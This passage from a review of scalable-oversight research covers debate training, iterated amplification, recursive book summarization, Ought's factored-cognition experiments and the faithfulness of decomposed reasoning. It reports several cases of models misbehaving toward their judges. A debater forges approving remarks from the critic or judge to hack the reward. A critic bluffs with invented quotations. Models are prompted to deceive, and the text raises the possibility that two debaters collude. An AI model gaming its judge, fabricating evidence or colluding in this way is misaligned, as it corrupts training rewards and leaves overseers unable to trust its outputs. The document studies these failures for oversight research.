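Because the gap is so small, small errors can change the percentage recovered considerably. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its confidence interval, and the other two figures stayed the same, the share recovered would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak was really higher at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

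After peaking, accuracy soon began to fall without a critic, even as Alice's reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held steady for much longer. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider this stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

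### What the models learned

Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell because she began to insert fake comments from Bob or the judge into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile, in order, during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice answered 128, which is the number of ways to divide letters 1 to 7 into finished and unfinished. She had assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, but letter 9 might already be finished or might arrive later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain,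 there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704. The judge accepted Alice's solution, in which she included approving remarks from Bob, who took no part in this run, and claimed that the judge would find it easy to follow.

This behavior did not appear when there was a critic. Bob sometimes found real mistakes. In one debate, Alice claimed that an expression had a minimum value that no three positive numbers could produce, and Bob explained the error in a few sentences. At other times he complained about skipped steps or trivial ambiguities in the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. Bob's usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he earned nothing by agreeing with a solution the judge accepted, and late in training he rarely conceded.

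In a post about their work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defense attorney, who argues a case whether or not the client is innocent. They accept that Bob may lie, since a developer would use only Alice's first answer. But they admit that he fell short even of this standard, as he wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "irrefutable" flaws.

This makes the word limits essential. In the early runs without them, Alice's accuracy collapsed as Bob's long critiques dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training normally leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A 150-word limit may protect the judge from bad critiques but also exclude some good ones, because Bob can't properly explain a subtle error in that space. Carro and colleagues also call debate a promising way to train models but consider judge exploitation an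 unsolved problem.

Kenton and colleagues tried other ways to stop Alice from fooling the judge. Asking the judge which of two solutions was better led to faster hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps also did worse than ordinary training without a critic.

In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside Alice were no better than no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary prompted critic was enough. One possible reason for the difference is that a model in training can learn a trick and use it on every problem. A fixed critic may keep missing the trick, while one that trains alongside the model can learn to expose it. Best-of-N avoids this problem because the model learns nothing from one question to the next.

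Accuracy under debate plateaued below the accuracy reached with true answers, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. Bob may be part of the reason. He learned to judge solutions well when rewarded for saying whether they were right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. He could evidently recognize many correct solutions, but the judge was either too hard to sway or too inconsistent for him to learn how to convince it.

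The judge's task may also have made good critiques less useful. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was sound. If Bob points out a real flaw in the reasoning, the answer might still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

### A weaker judge and a misleading prompt

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues made the judge much weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems on its own, so it depended more on the debaters.

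With the weaker judge, verdicts deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critique, and slowest when Alice could also write a rebuttal. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it nearly matched her accuracy under the stronger judge with a single critique. Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge because the verdicts were already holding up. Elasky and colleagues had allowed that rebuttals might still help in training, and these runs support that possibility.

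In their speeches, Bob relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice used capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals. The extra turn seems to have helped because it gave the judge a reason to recheck the mathematics, though it did not make either side more honest.

The team also tested whether training would correct a model prompted to deceive. They told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, and Bob to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. At first, Alice followed the prompt, though not always skillfully; one solution included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." After enough training, Alice ignored the prompt and solved the problems, with about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary runs. The same shift occurred without a critic, but debate again reached a higher peak and kept the judge more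 reliable.

When the judge was weak, Bob kept following his deceptive prompt. He invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. In experiments by Wells and colleagues, solutions also improved while the critic misled the judge.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, which seems right. Alice's only reason to give wrong answers was an instruction in her prompt, and the easiest way to earn rewards was to ignore it. A model with a goal of its own might find a way to keep that goal and still win. Two such models could also cooperate to fool the judge instead of competing. Kenton and colleagues say in their post that debate gives reliable rewards only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, so they want to begin debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude.

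The researchers see debate's main benefit as preventing misalignment by removing the mistakes in rewards that might cause it. For example, a programming model that earns rewards by tampering with its tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. The experiment measured only accuracy in mathematics and the quality of the judge's verdicts, so the link between mistaken rewards and a model's wider behavior remains a hypothesis.

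### Why the two training studies differ

Wells and colleagues saw the judge's verdicts get worse under debate, while Kenton and colleagues saw debate protect them. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Mostly within the debaters' ability already | Difficult enough that about a third of answers were wrong at first |
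| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No fixed limit |
| Critique | At most 768 tokens | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Last speech in the longer game | Critic | Alice |

The limit on critique length is probably the most important difference. A critique of 768 tokens can run to more than 500 words, several times what Bob was allowed. When Kenton and colleagues removed their own limit, Bob also came to dominate the game. The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest, since both found that a critic with enough space learns to convince the judge without being right.

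Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. Easy problems also give the critic worse incentives. If 90% of solutions are correct, an honest critic can win at most 10% of debates against a perfect judge, so almost all of its further gains have to come from discrediting correct solutions. If a third of solutions are wrong, the critic can win many more debates by finding real mistakes.

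The strength of the judge may have affected how quickly training went wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was easily swayed by intimidation, but a judge as capable as the debaters only slowed the critic down. Speaking order probably mattered in the longer games, since a critic that speaks last can make a false claim that its opponent can't answer. Speaking order can't explain why the shorter games differed, because the critic spoke last in both studies.

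Neither team varied these features one at a time. A useful next experiment would repeat the Qwen3 training with a 100-word limit on critiques, and then again with harder problems. If the limit alone kept the judge's verdicts stable, problem difficulty would matter less than Kenton and colleagues suppose.

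## Training a model on decomposed answers

In iterated amplification, a model learns from answers that it helped a supervisor put together. There is no judge, unlike in debate training, which rewards a model for persuading one.

### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues call the supervisor H and the model X. One cycle works as follows:

1. H receives a question from the training set.
2. H writes a subquestion and X answers it. H can use this answer when choosing the next subquestion.
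3. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give the combined answer when it sees only the original question. Researchers call this step distillation.
5. The improved X answers H's subquestions in the next cycle.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those, which lets H handle slightly harder ones. In each cycle H splits a question only once, because X answers the parts directly. If training goes well, X eventually approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of H, although H never works through the whole tree of subquestions.

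If H is a person, asking H to help with every training example would take far too long. A second model, H′, therefore learns to imitate H from records of H's work. Each record contains a question, the subquestions, X's answers and H's final answer, and H′ is trained to predict the parts H wrote. H′ then produces the examples that X trains on. H still has to supply new records throughout training, because X's answers keep changing and H′ has to learn how H would respond to them.

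The training set must include the subquestions as well as the questions that someone wants answered, because X is trained only on questions in the set. If a city trained X only on which of two transit designs is better, X would never learn to estimate construction costs, and its guesses about them would go into H's answers. For a real task, the developer would have to work out in advance what kinds of subquestions will come up at every level.

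### Two cycles by hand

One of the paper's tasks uses permutations. A permutation σ sends each item in a list to a position, with no two items going to the same one. Here is an example with eight items:

| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(*x*) | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The question is where an item ends up after *k* applications of σ, written σ<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*). H splits it with two rules:

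σ<sup>2*k*</sup>(*x*) = σ<sup>*k*</sup>(σ<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*))

σ<sup>2*k*+1</sup>(*x*) = σ(σ<sup>*k*</sup>(σ<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*)))

H can look up a single application in the table and always gets the right answer. X has to answer everything else.

In the first cycle, H gets the question σ<sup>2</sup>(1). It looks up σ(1) = 3 and σ(3) = 5, and answers 5. It finds σ<sup>2</sup>(5) = 8 in the same way. X trains on these answers and learns to apply σ twice in one step.

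In the second cycle, H gets σ<sup>4</sup>(1). It asks X for σ<sup>2</sup>(1) and receives 5, then asks for σ<sup>2</sup>(5) and receives 8. H answers 8, and X trains on that answer. Following the table one step at a time from 1 gives 3, 5, 2 and then 8, which is the same result.

Each cycle doubles the highest power X can compute, so five are enough for the 63rd power, the highest in the experiment. In practice the stages overlap, because training mixes questions of all sizes. X is also trained on many different permutations, so it can't memorize one table and has to learn a method that works for all of them.

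Suppose X had wrongly answered 4 for σ<sup>2</sup>(5). H would have answered 4 for σ<sup>4</sup>(1) without noticing, and X would have trained on the mistake. Training can still correct the error, because H keeps answering σ<sup>2</sup> questions from the table. If the training set contained only fourth powers, nothing would correct X's errors on second powers.

Small errors also grow from level to level. Suppose X is right 99% of the time on second powers, its errors are independent, and it copies each new level faithfully. It will then be right about 98% of the time on fourth powers and 85% on thirty-second powers. Christiano and colleagues saw a slight loss of accuracy at each level.

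### Five tasks with known answers

The experiments covered five tasks. The last column shows how many times training consulted H:

| Task | Question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | Where does an item end up after many applications? | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
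| Connected groups | What label belongs to the group of linked points that contains this one? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X first had to produce each answer that X trained on.

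Amplification used at most 24,000 queries to H, far fewer than the tens of millions of correct answers used in supervised learning. A computer can easily supply millions of answers to puzzles like these, but a human expert could not. Splitting a question is also easier than answering it alone, so Christiano and colleagues expect some of this reduction in the supervisor's work to carry over to realistic tasks, though H′ would need many more examples.

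The results show that the training loop can be stable. X's answers improved even though it learned from a team that included X itself, with no outside measure of success. H sometimes helped by catching errors. In the shortest-path task, for instance, H checked whether the next point on X's route was linked to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it was not.

Christiano and colleagues make clear that their experiments do not show that amplification works with people. H was a hand-written program, so the experiments did not test whether people can split real tasks or whether a model can learn messier ways of splitting them. The correct answers were also easy to compute, which made the model's answers easy to score, and the training sets already covered every subquestion. X learned by imitating the combined answers, but the team expects many applications to use those answers to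 build a reward instead.

### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tests a related method with human supervisors and ordinary language. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the GPT-3 models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized every passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and kept combining the results until one summary covered the book. This usually took three levels of combining. At each level, the model also saw as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, so it could follow the story.

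People gave feedback on one summary at a time by writing a better one or choosing between two. The model learned first from the written summaries and then, through reinforcement learning, from the choices. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, which together was over 50 times as long as a single task took when the work was divided.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. They wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were rated much lower than the human ones.

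Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because they contained the errors from every level below. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Other information is lost because it doesn't seem important in any single passage. A novel may build up a character's resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

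The final summaries often read like lists of events. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best summary from a model trained only on written examples mentions a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, then moves straight to Middle East policy. A question-answering test roughly measures how much the last summarization step lost. A separate model answered questions about stories using the largest model's summaries, and its answers were scored by how closely their wording matched reference answers. It scored 21.0 with the summaries one level below the final one and 18.5 with the final summary. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the final summary is much shorter.

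The feedback could not correct many of these errors because people judged each summary only against the text it was based on. Above the lowest level, that text was the model's own summaries. Once one summary had misreported a dance as a marriage proposal, the next was supposed to repeat the mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the original book, but this would have complicated the task, and their models could not process enough text at once.

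Training on the upper levels was also disappointing. A model trained only on each book's opening passages and one summary combining them did about as well as models trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why or rule out a bug. One possible cause is that raters agreed less when working from incoherent summaries, which would make their feedback less reliable at the upper levels.

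This experiment meets one of amplification's main conditions better than the puzzles do, because people supervised summaries of books they had not read. But they could have read the books in a day or two, so they lacked time rather than ability. Wu and colleagues also did not distill the process into a single model that summarizes a book directly. That would have required a model able to read a whole book at once, which was impractical in 2021 but is much more practical now.

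### Later training on a model's own answers

Several later methods train a model on improved versions of its own answers, but they don't always improve the answers by splitting the question. The company Deep Cogito says in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) that it trains models with iterated distillation and amplification, a common name for the approach of Christiano and colleagues. According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big, releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the model writes out its reasoning during training and then trains on it. The amplification comes from longer reasoning, not from a supervisor who divides the work. In *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026), the model repeatedly reads its latest solution and writes a revised one, and the later solutions become training material. A mistake that the model can't recognize may survive every revision.

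*LADDER* (2025) has a model write easier variants of problems it can't solve and practice on those first. Accuracy on undergraduate integration problems rose from 1% to 82%. However, a formal verifier checks the answers, so the supervisor can recognize a correct solution to the whole problem. Amplification is intended for cases where no such check exists.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the original algorithm. The model answers the parts of a problem, a rule combines those answers, and the model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. Each round moves on to larger problems. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the answers those models gave directly to the same large problems.

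| Task | Before these rounds | Trained on direct answers | Trained on joined answers | Original model, test problem split for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through 2–13 rooms | 0% | 0% | 80.9% | 88.6% |
| Sums of 8–23 digit numbers | 0% | 0% | 93.7% | 23.2% |
| Longest run of one symbol in a string | 59.8% | 75.9% | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| Programs of 2–6 commands | 5.2% | At most 11% | 88.1% | 94.9% |

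For routes and programs, joining correct parts always gives a correct whole. Distillation lowered accuracy on these tasks by seven or eight points, but the distilled model could answer in one pass, without anyone splitting the problem.

Addition is different because the joining rule can fail. For example, 1160 + 2245 is split into 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, and the rule joins these results into 33105. The correct answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 has to carry into the 33. Shin and colleagues left such problems out of training. The trained model still solved most sums that needed a carry between blocks, perhaps because it had learned to carry within blocks. This supports Christiano and colleagues' expectation that a distilled model need not follow the decomposition that produced its training data. When the training data included the faulty answers, accuracy was only 33.5%.

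The model did not always generalize this well. Joining the strings 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule compares only the runs inside each part, so it gives four. Removing such cases leaves no examples where joining the parts creates a longer run than either part contains. Accuracy averaged 97.6% but fell almost to zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run within a part.

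Shin and colleagues give a simple condition for when joined answers make better training material than direct ones. Let ε be the share of problems on which the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ the share on which the rule would fail even with correct parts. The share of wrong joined answers is then at most

ε + ξ,

so joined answers are better whenever this sum is below the model's error rate on whole problems. In the first round of the programming task, 91% of joined answers were correct, compared with 8% of direct ones. But ε can grow quickly. With ten parts, each right 90% of the time, anywhere from 90% to none of the joined answers could be fully correct, depending on whether the errors fall on the same problems. In the route task, a model that began with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of only 19.4% on longer routes.

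Joined answers can give reinforcement learning a useful start even when some are wrong. On a task with five successive changes to a string, reinforcement learning alone never found a correct answer, so it earned no reward. After brief training on joined answers, 77% of which were correct, it reached 19.2% accuracy with half as much generated text.

The team also used questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, such as "When did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" The model first names George III, then looks for the year of his death. Training on joined answers beat training on direct answers by 11 to 17 points, depending on the size of the model. But only 45–65% of the joined answers in the first round were correct. In the last step, which is the closest equivalent to H's job of combining answers, the model had to answer the original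 question using its earlier answers, and it made most of its errors there.

None of these tasks required a supervisor to split a problem that the supervisor could not solve. Shin and colleagues supplied the splits and first trained the models on correct answers to the parts. They built most of the large problems by joining small ones, as MuSiQue's creators did, so they already had the splits. Shin and colleagues also knew exactly when carrying would break the addition rule. A supervisor facing a task beyond human ability might not know where combining fails, and could end up with a result closer to the unfiltered one.

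Splitting a task into subtasks can also miss the question the task was meant to answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment on detecting deception in which the subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

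## Decomposing tasks with people and prompted models

Amplification assumes that a supervisor can split a hard question into parts and combine the answers. The training experiments hardly tested this assumption, because they used puzzles with known ways of splitting them. Ought, a non-profit research lab, began testing it in 2018 with people working on ordinary questions, and later gave the parts to language models.

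### The factored cognition hypothesis

In 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought presented the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people or machines can do hard thinking in small, mostly independent pieces, even if nobody sees the whole problem.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person with 15 minutes at a computer can look up facts and do calculations, but can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose this person can hand 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the second layer alone has 10,000 workers, still with only 15 minutes each. Which problems such a group could solve is an open question.

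Ought wanted small pieces because they make good training data. If someone works on a narrow question with little background, a record of their actions captures most of what went into the answer, so a model can learn to imitate the work. The hypothesis looks weakest for problems that people solve by slowly building up understanding. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook is much easier for a reader who has done the earlier exercises, and a worker with 15 minutes would need all of that understanding written down.

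### Passing work between people

Ought (2018) tried two ways of dividing work. In the first, a web app called Mosaic showed each participant one question from a tree. The participant could answer it or write subquestions for others, generally within 90 seconds. Groups of 7 to 10 people from AI research organizations met for seven one-hour sessions and worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test.

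The groups finished only a few of the questions. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It also found the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. To save time, Ought added "oracles," participants with full background information who directly answered the subquestions least useful for testing whether decomposition works.

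In the second design, Relay, people worked one after another on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each person worked for ten minutes and left notes for the next. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four.

This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because fifteen of the problems received fewer than five attempts, or less than 50 minutes of work, and some participants could not have solved the problems alone. Participants had to learn to spend part of their ten minutes making the next person's job easier, such as by restating the problem or writing tests. They also inherited bugs from strangers whose work they had no time to check. Ought called its experiments exploratory and said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard."

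### Checking an argument in pieces

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a switch from having participants produce answers in pieces to having them evaluate experts' answers in pieces, which Ought called factored evaluation. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. If an expert or a model can already answer a question, there is also little point in rebuilding that ability from small steps. Finally, a judgment that one answer is better than another can serve as a reward in training, while a demonstration only gives the model something to copy.

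In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which a different judge decided which expert had answered it honestly. Eventually, a judge had to choose without asking anything. This setup resembles a debate in which no judge sees the whole exchange.

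These trees also grew too large. One ran for over two months and took 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people without reaching a verdict. Ought then had the experts agree on one branch to explore and accept each other's answers on the other branches, roughly as debaters do when they argue over a single point. Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good questioning strategies by playing, but many of their strategies suited only this game. Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, so it moved to a simpler test.

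For that test, Ought (2020) asked experts to write claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. The expert considered each claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert argued for it with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. A judge saw one step, without the rest of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if all of its steps passed.

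The analysis covered 49 arguments, about half of them for false claims:

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Subclaims with quotations, and the claim with subclaims | 42% | 91% | 69% |

These figures are biased upward because Ought chose the passing rule for each row after seeing the results. In the last row, a step passed only if every judge gave it about 23% or more. When a step needed a median estimate above 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought therefore calls the method brittle.

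The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, but they shared a tendency to believe what they read. Their average estimates were mostly above 50%, even for false claims.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film criticized Chinese communism and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading. The claim doesn't follow even if both subclaims are true, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals could contain only quotations, which can't show that evidence is missing.

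In another case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats," which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Clues to their real age were too scattered through the review to fit into a short quotation. Ought suggested allowing written explanations and larger trees, but had not tested either.

### A harness for language models

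Ought had always planned to automate its participants' work. In 2019 it considered models too weak for open-ended reasoning, but it trained GPT-2 to split questions in two narrow areas. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, for example, the model was supposed to break the question into finding the volume of the frog and of a cell, then dividing. Its steps matched a person's only 15% of the time. On another set of questions, a system that also searched Google got about 30% right. EleutherAI, another research group, used decomposition to help GPT-3 complete arithmetic tasks that it could not otherwise do.

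By 2022, Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. Ought described itself as a "product-driven research lab" and considered building products one of the best ways to affect AI safety. Its researchers worried that if developers rewarded models only for results, the models would learn to produce whatever looks good. They expected this kind of training to give better performance unless it became easier for developers to have models work in visible steps.

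The usual way to run a decomposition with prompted models is a harness, an ordinary program that decides what to ask the model and when. A typical one has these parts:

1. **A splitter.** The program asks the model to write subquestions. For "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" it might ask when each band formed.
2. **Workers.** Each subquestion goes to a separate call of the model. In a strictly factored design, a worker's context, the text it receives, contains the subquestion and general instructions but not the original question.
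3. **Links between questions.** If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the program waits for that answer and inserts it.
4. **A combiner.** A final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers, here 1996 and 2004, and answers yes.
5. **Limits.** The program caps the levels of splitting and the total number of calls or tokens. A worker at the lowest level has to answer directly.
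6. **A trace.** The program saves every prompt and reply, so that a person can find the step where something went wrong.

The limits matter because trees grow quickly. With five subquestions per question and three levels of splitting, there are 125 questions at the bottom and 31 above them. Each bottom question takes one call to answer, and each of the 31 takes one call to split it and another to combine the answers, so the whole tree takes 187 calls. A fourth level brings the total to 937.

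In September 2022, Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a free tool that records a harness as it runs and displays the model calls as an expandable tree. Instead of reading hundreds of replies in a row, a developer can open any call to see the exact prompt and reply, or list all calls of one kind and compare them.

### Refining a program by hand

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how they used ICE at Ought. They began with a simple program, ran it on papers for which they had correct answers, looked through the trace for the step that failed, and changed that step. Then they ran it again. Accuracy on questions held back for testing improved a great deal:

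| Task | Test answers | Simple program | Refined program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to a treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The simple program picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and answered from it. In the placebo task, the program first had to say whether a trial used a placebo at all. It got 14 trials wrong, and each time it had missed the paragraph that settled the matter. The team changed the program to ask the question of every paragraph and combine the answers, which helped raise accuracy on this part from 71% to 98%. They also added a more elaborate line of reasoning that identified the groups in each trial and asked whether one of them received a placebo. The trace showed that this contributed almost nothing.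 (A plain keyword search scored 94%, but it was hopeless at describing the placebo.)

Some of the improvement in the other tasks had little to do with splitting. On treatment adherence, a better way of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and adding examples of good answers to the prompt raised it to 70%. The team then applied the same design to the language-processing papers, where it again performed best of the designs they tried. This is decent evidence that the design works beyond the medical papers it was developed on.

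People did all the diagnosing and rewriting, and they always had the correct answers. The study shows that decomposition can make a system more capable and easier to repair under these conditions. A supervisor without the correct answers could still read the trace, but wouldn't know which runs had gone wrong.

### Whether the steps explain the answer

Reading a trace is useful only if its steps produced the answer. A model can write sensible reasoning and still choose its answer for another reason, such as a hint from the user. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They gave an Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three methods. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one text. In chain-of-thought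 decomposition, it writes and answers subquestions, still in one text. In factored decomposition, a harness sends each subquestion to a separate worker.

Since nobody can observe a model's real reasoning directly, the team used indirect tests:

- They cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model gave the same answer anyway. If it did, it hadn't needed the rest.
- They inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed.
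- They had the user suggest a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell. The model's reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, so a fall meant that something outside the stated reasoning had influenced the answer.

| | Examples only, no reasoning | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
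| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 16.6 points | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful method in all three tests, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of chain of thought. The loss in the last row was smaller probably because the method uses separate contexts, and a worker whose context leaves out the user's suggestion can't adjust its answer to fit. Writing subquestions in one continuous text gave no such protection and did worse than ordinary chain of thought.

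The same separation probably lowered accuracy somewhat, because the splitter sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. The result in the second row is also a weakness, because if one inserted mistake changes a third of the answers, one bad worker can do a lot of damage. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, and they expected that training a model to decompose questions might reduce the loss of accuracy.

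### How errors add up

Suppose that a task has 20 steps, all of them must be right, and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole task is right is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%.

Now suppose that three workers try each step and the majority answer goes forward. Each step is then right with probability

0.95<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.95<sup>2</sup> × 0.05 ≈ 0.9928,

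and the whole task is right about 86% of the time. This takes 60 calls instead of 20.

Spending the 60 calls on three complete runs and voting on the final answers would work much worse than voting on each step, which stops a mistake before later steps build on it. At least two of the three runs would be right only 29% of the time. If wrong runs never agreed with one another and the program chose at random when all three answers differed, it would be right 44% of the time.

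This calculation depends on the workers making different mistakes. If every copy of the model gets the same 5% of steps wrong in the same way, the three workers agree on the wrong answers and the result stays at 36%. If every copy fails on the same 2% of steps and the remaining errors are random, voting raises the result to 63%, and adding more workers could never take it above 67% (0.98<sup>20</sup>). Shared errors seem likely in practice. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes by one model were almost perfectly correlated on tricky comparisons, and Ought's human judges shared a bias towards believing claims.

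Voting on the parts also can't fix a mistake in how they are combined. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that when models answered all of a question's subquestions correctly, they still got the question itself wrong about 40% of the time. The argument about the film banned in China had the same weakness.

Judges' errors also add up across the steps of an argument, because under Ought's rule a claim fails if judges reject any step. If they wrongly reject 5% of sound steps, an honest 20-step argument passes only 36% of the time. More lenient judges would accept more honest arguments but also more dishonest ones, particularly when nobody can find the faulty step.

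### Longer tasks and equal compute

To test whether splitting a task is worthwhile, researchers should compare it with a single model given the same compute. The existing comparisons don't equalize compute. In the placebo task, a single call with the paper in the prompt described 30% of placebos correctly, against 65% for the refined program, but the program made many more calls. In the faithfulness study, chain of thought was more accurate even though factored decomposition used extra calls for its workers, so equal compute would probably have widened chain of thought's lead. Splitting looks even worse with human workers, since one person could answer an SAT question in a fraction of the group's time. It makes most sense when no single worker can take in the whole task.

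If errors are random, voting can in principle support very long tasks. With 15 independent tries per step, each right 95% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 5.5 million steps. A million-step task would then finish without a mistake about 83% of the time. But if one step in 10,000 misleads most copies of the model, the task contains about 100 such steps and will almost certainly fail.

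*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a success on this scale. Confirming that there were no errors requires a way to recognize every error, so the result is evidence about capability rather than oversight. Work on recursive language models, which call themselves on pieces of an input too long to handle at once, also mainly tests capability. In a test of oversight, a supervisor who doesn't know the right answers would do the checking, as in Ought's work with film reviews, and some workers would try to get a wrong answer accepted.

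## Arguments too long to check

Splitting a long argument into small steps makes each step easier to check, but a supervisor may not have time to check them all. In debate, the critic picks a doubtful step, the debate moves to that step, and the judge checks only the point where the debate ends. This works if the critic can find the error, which may be impossible in a long argument.

### Following one branch

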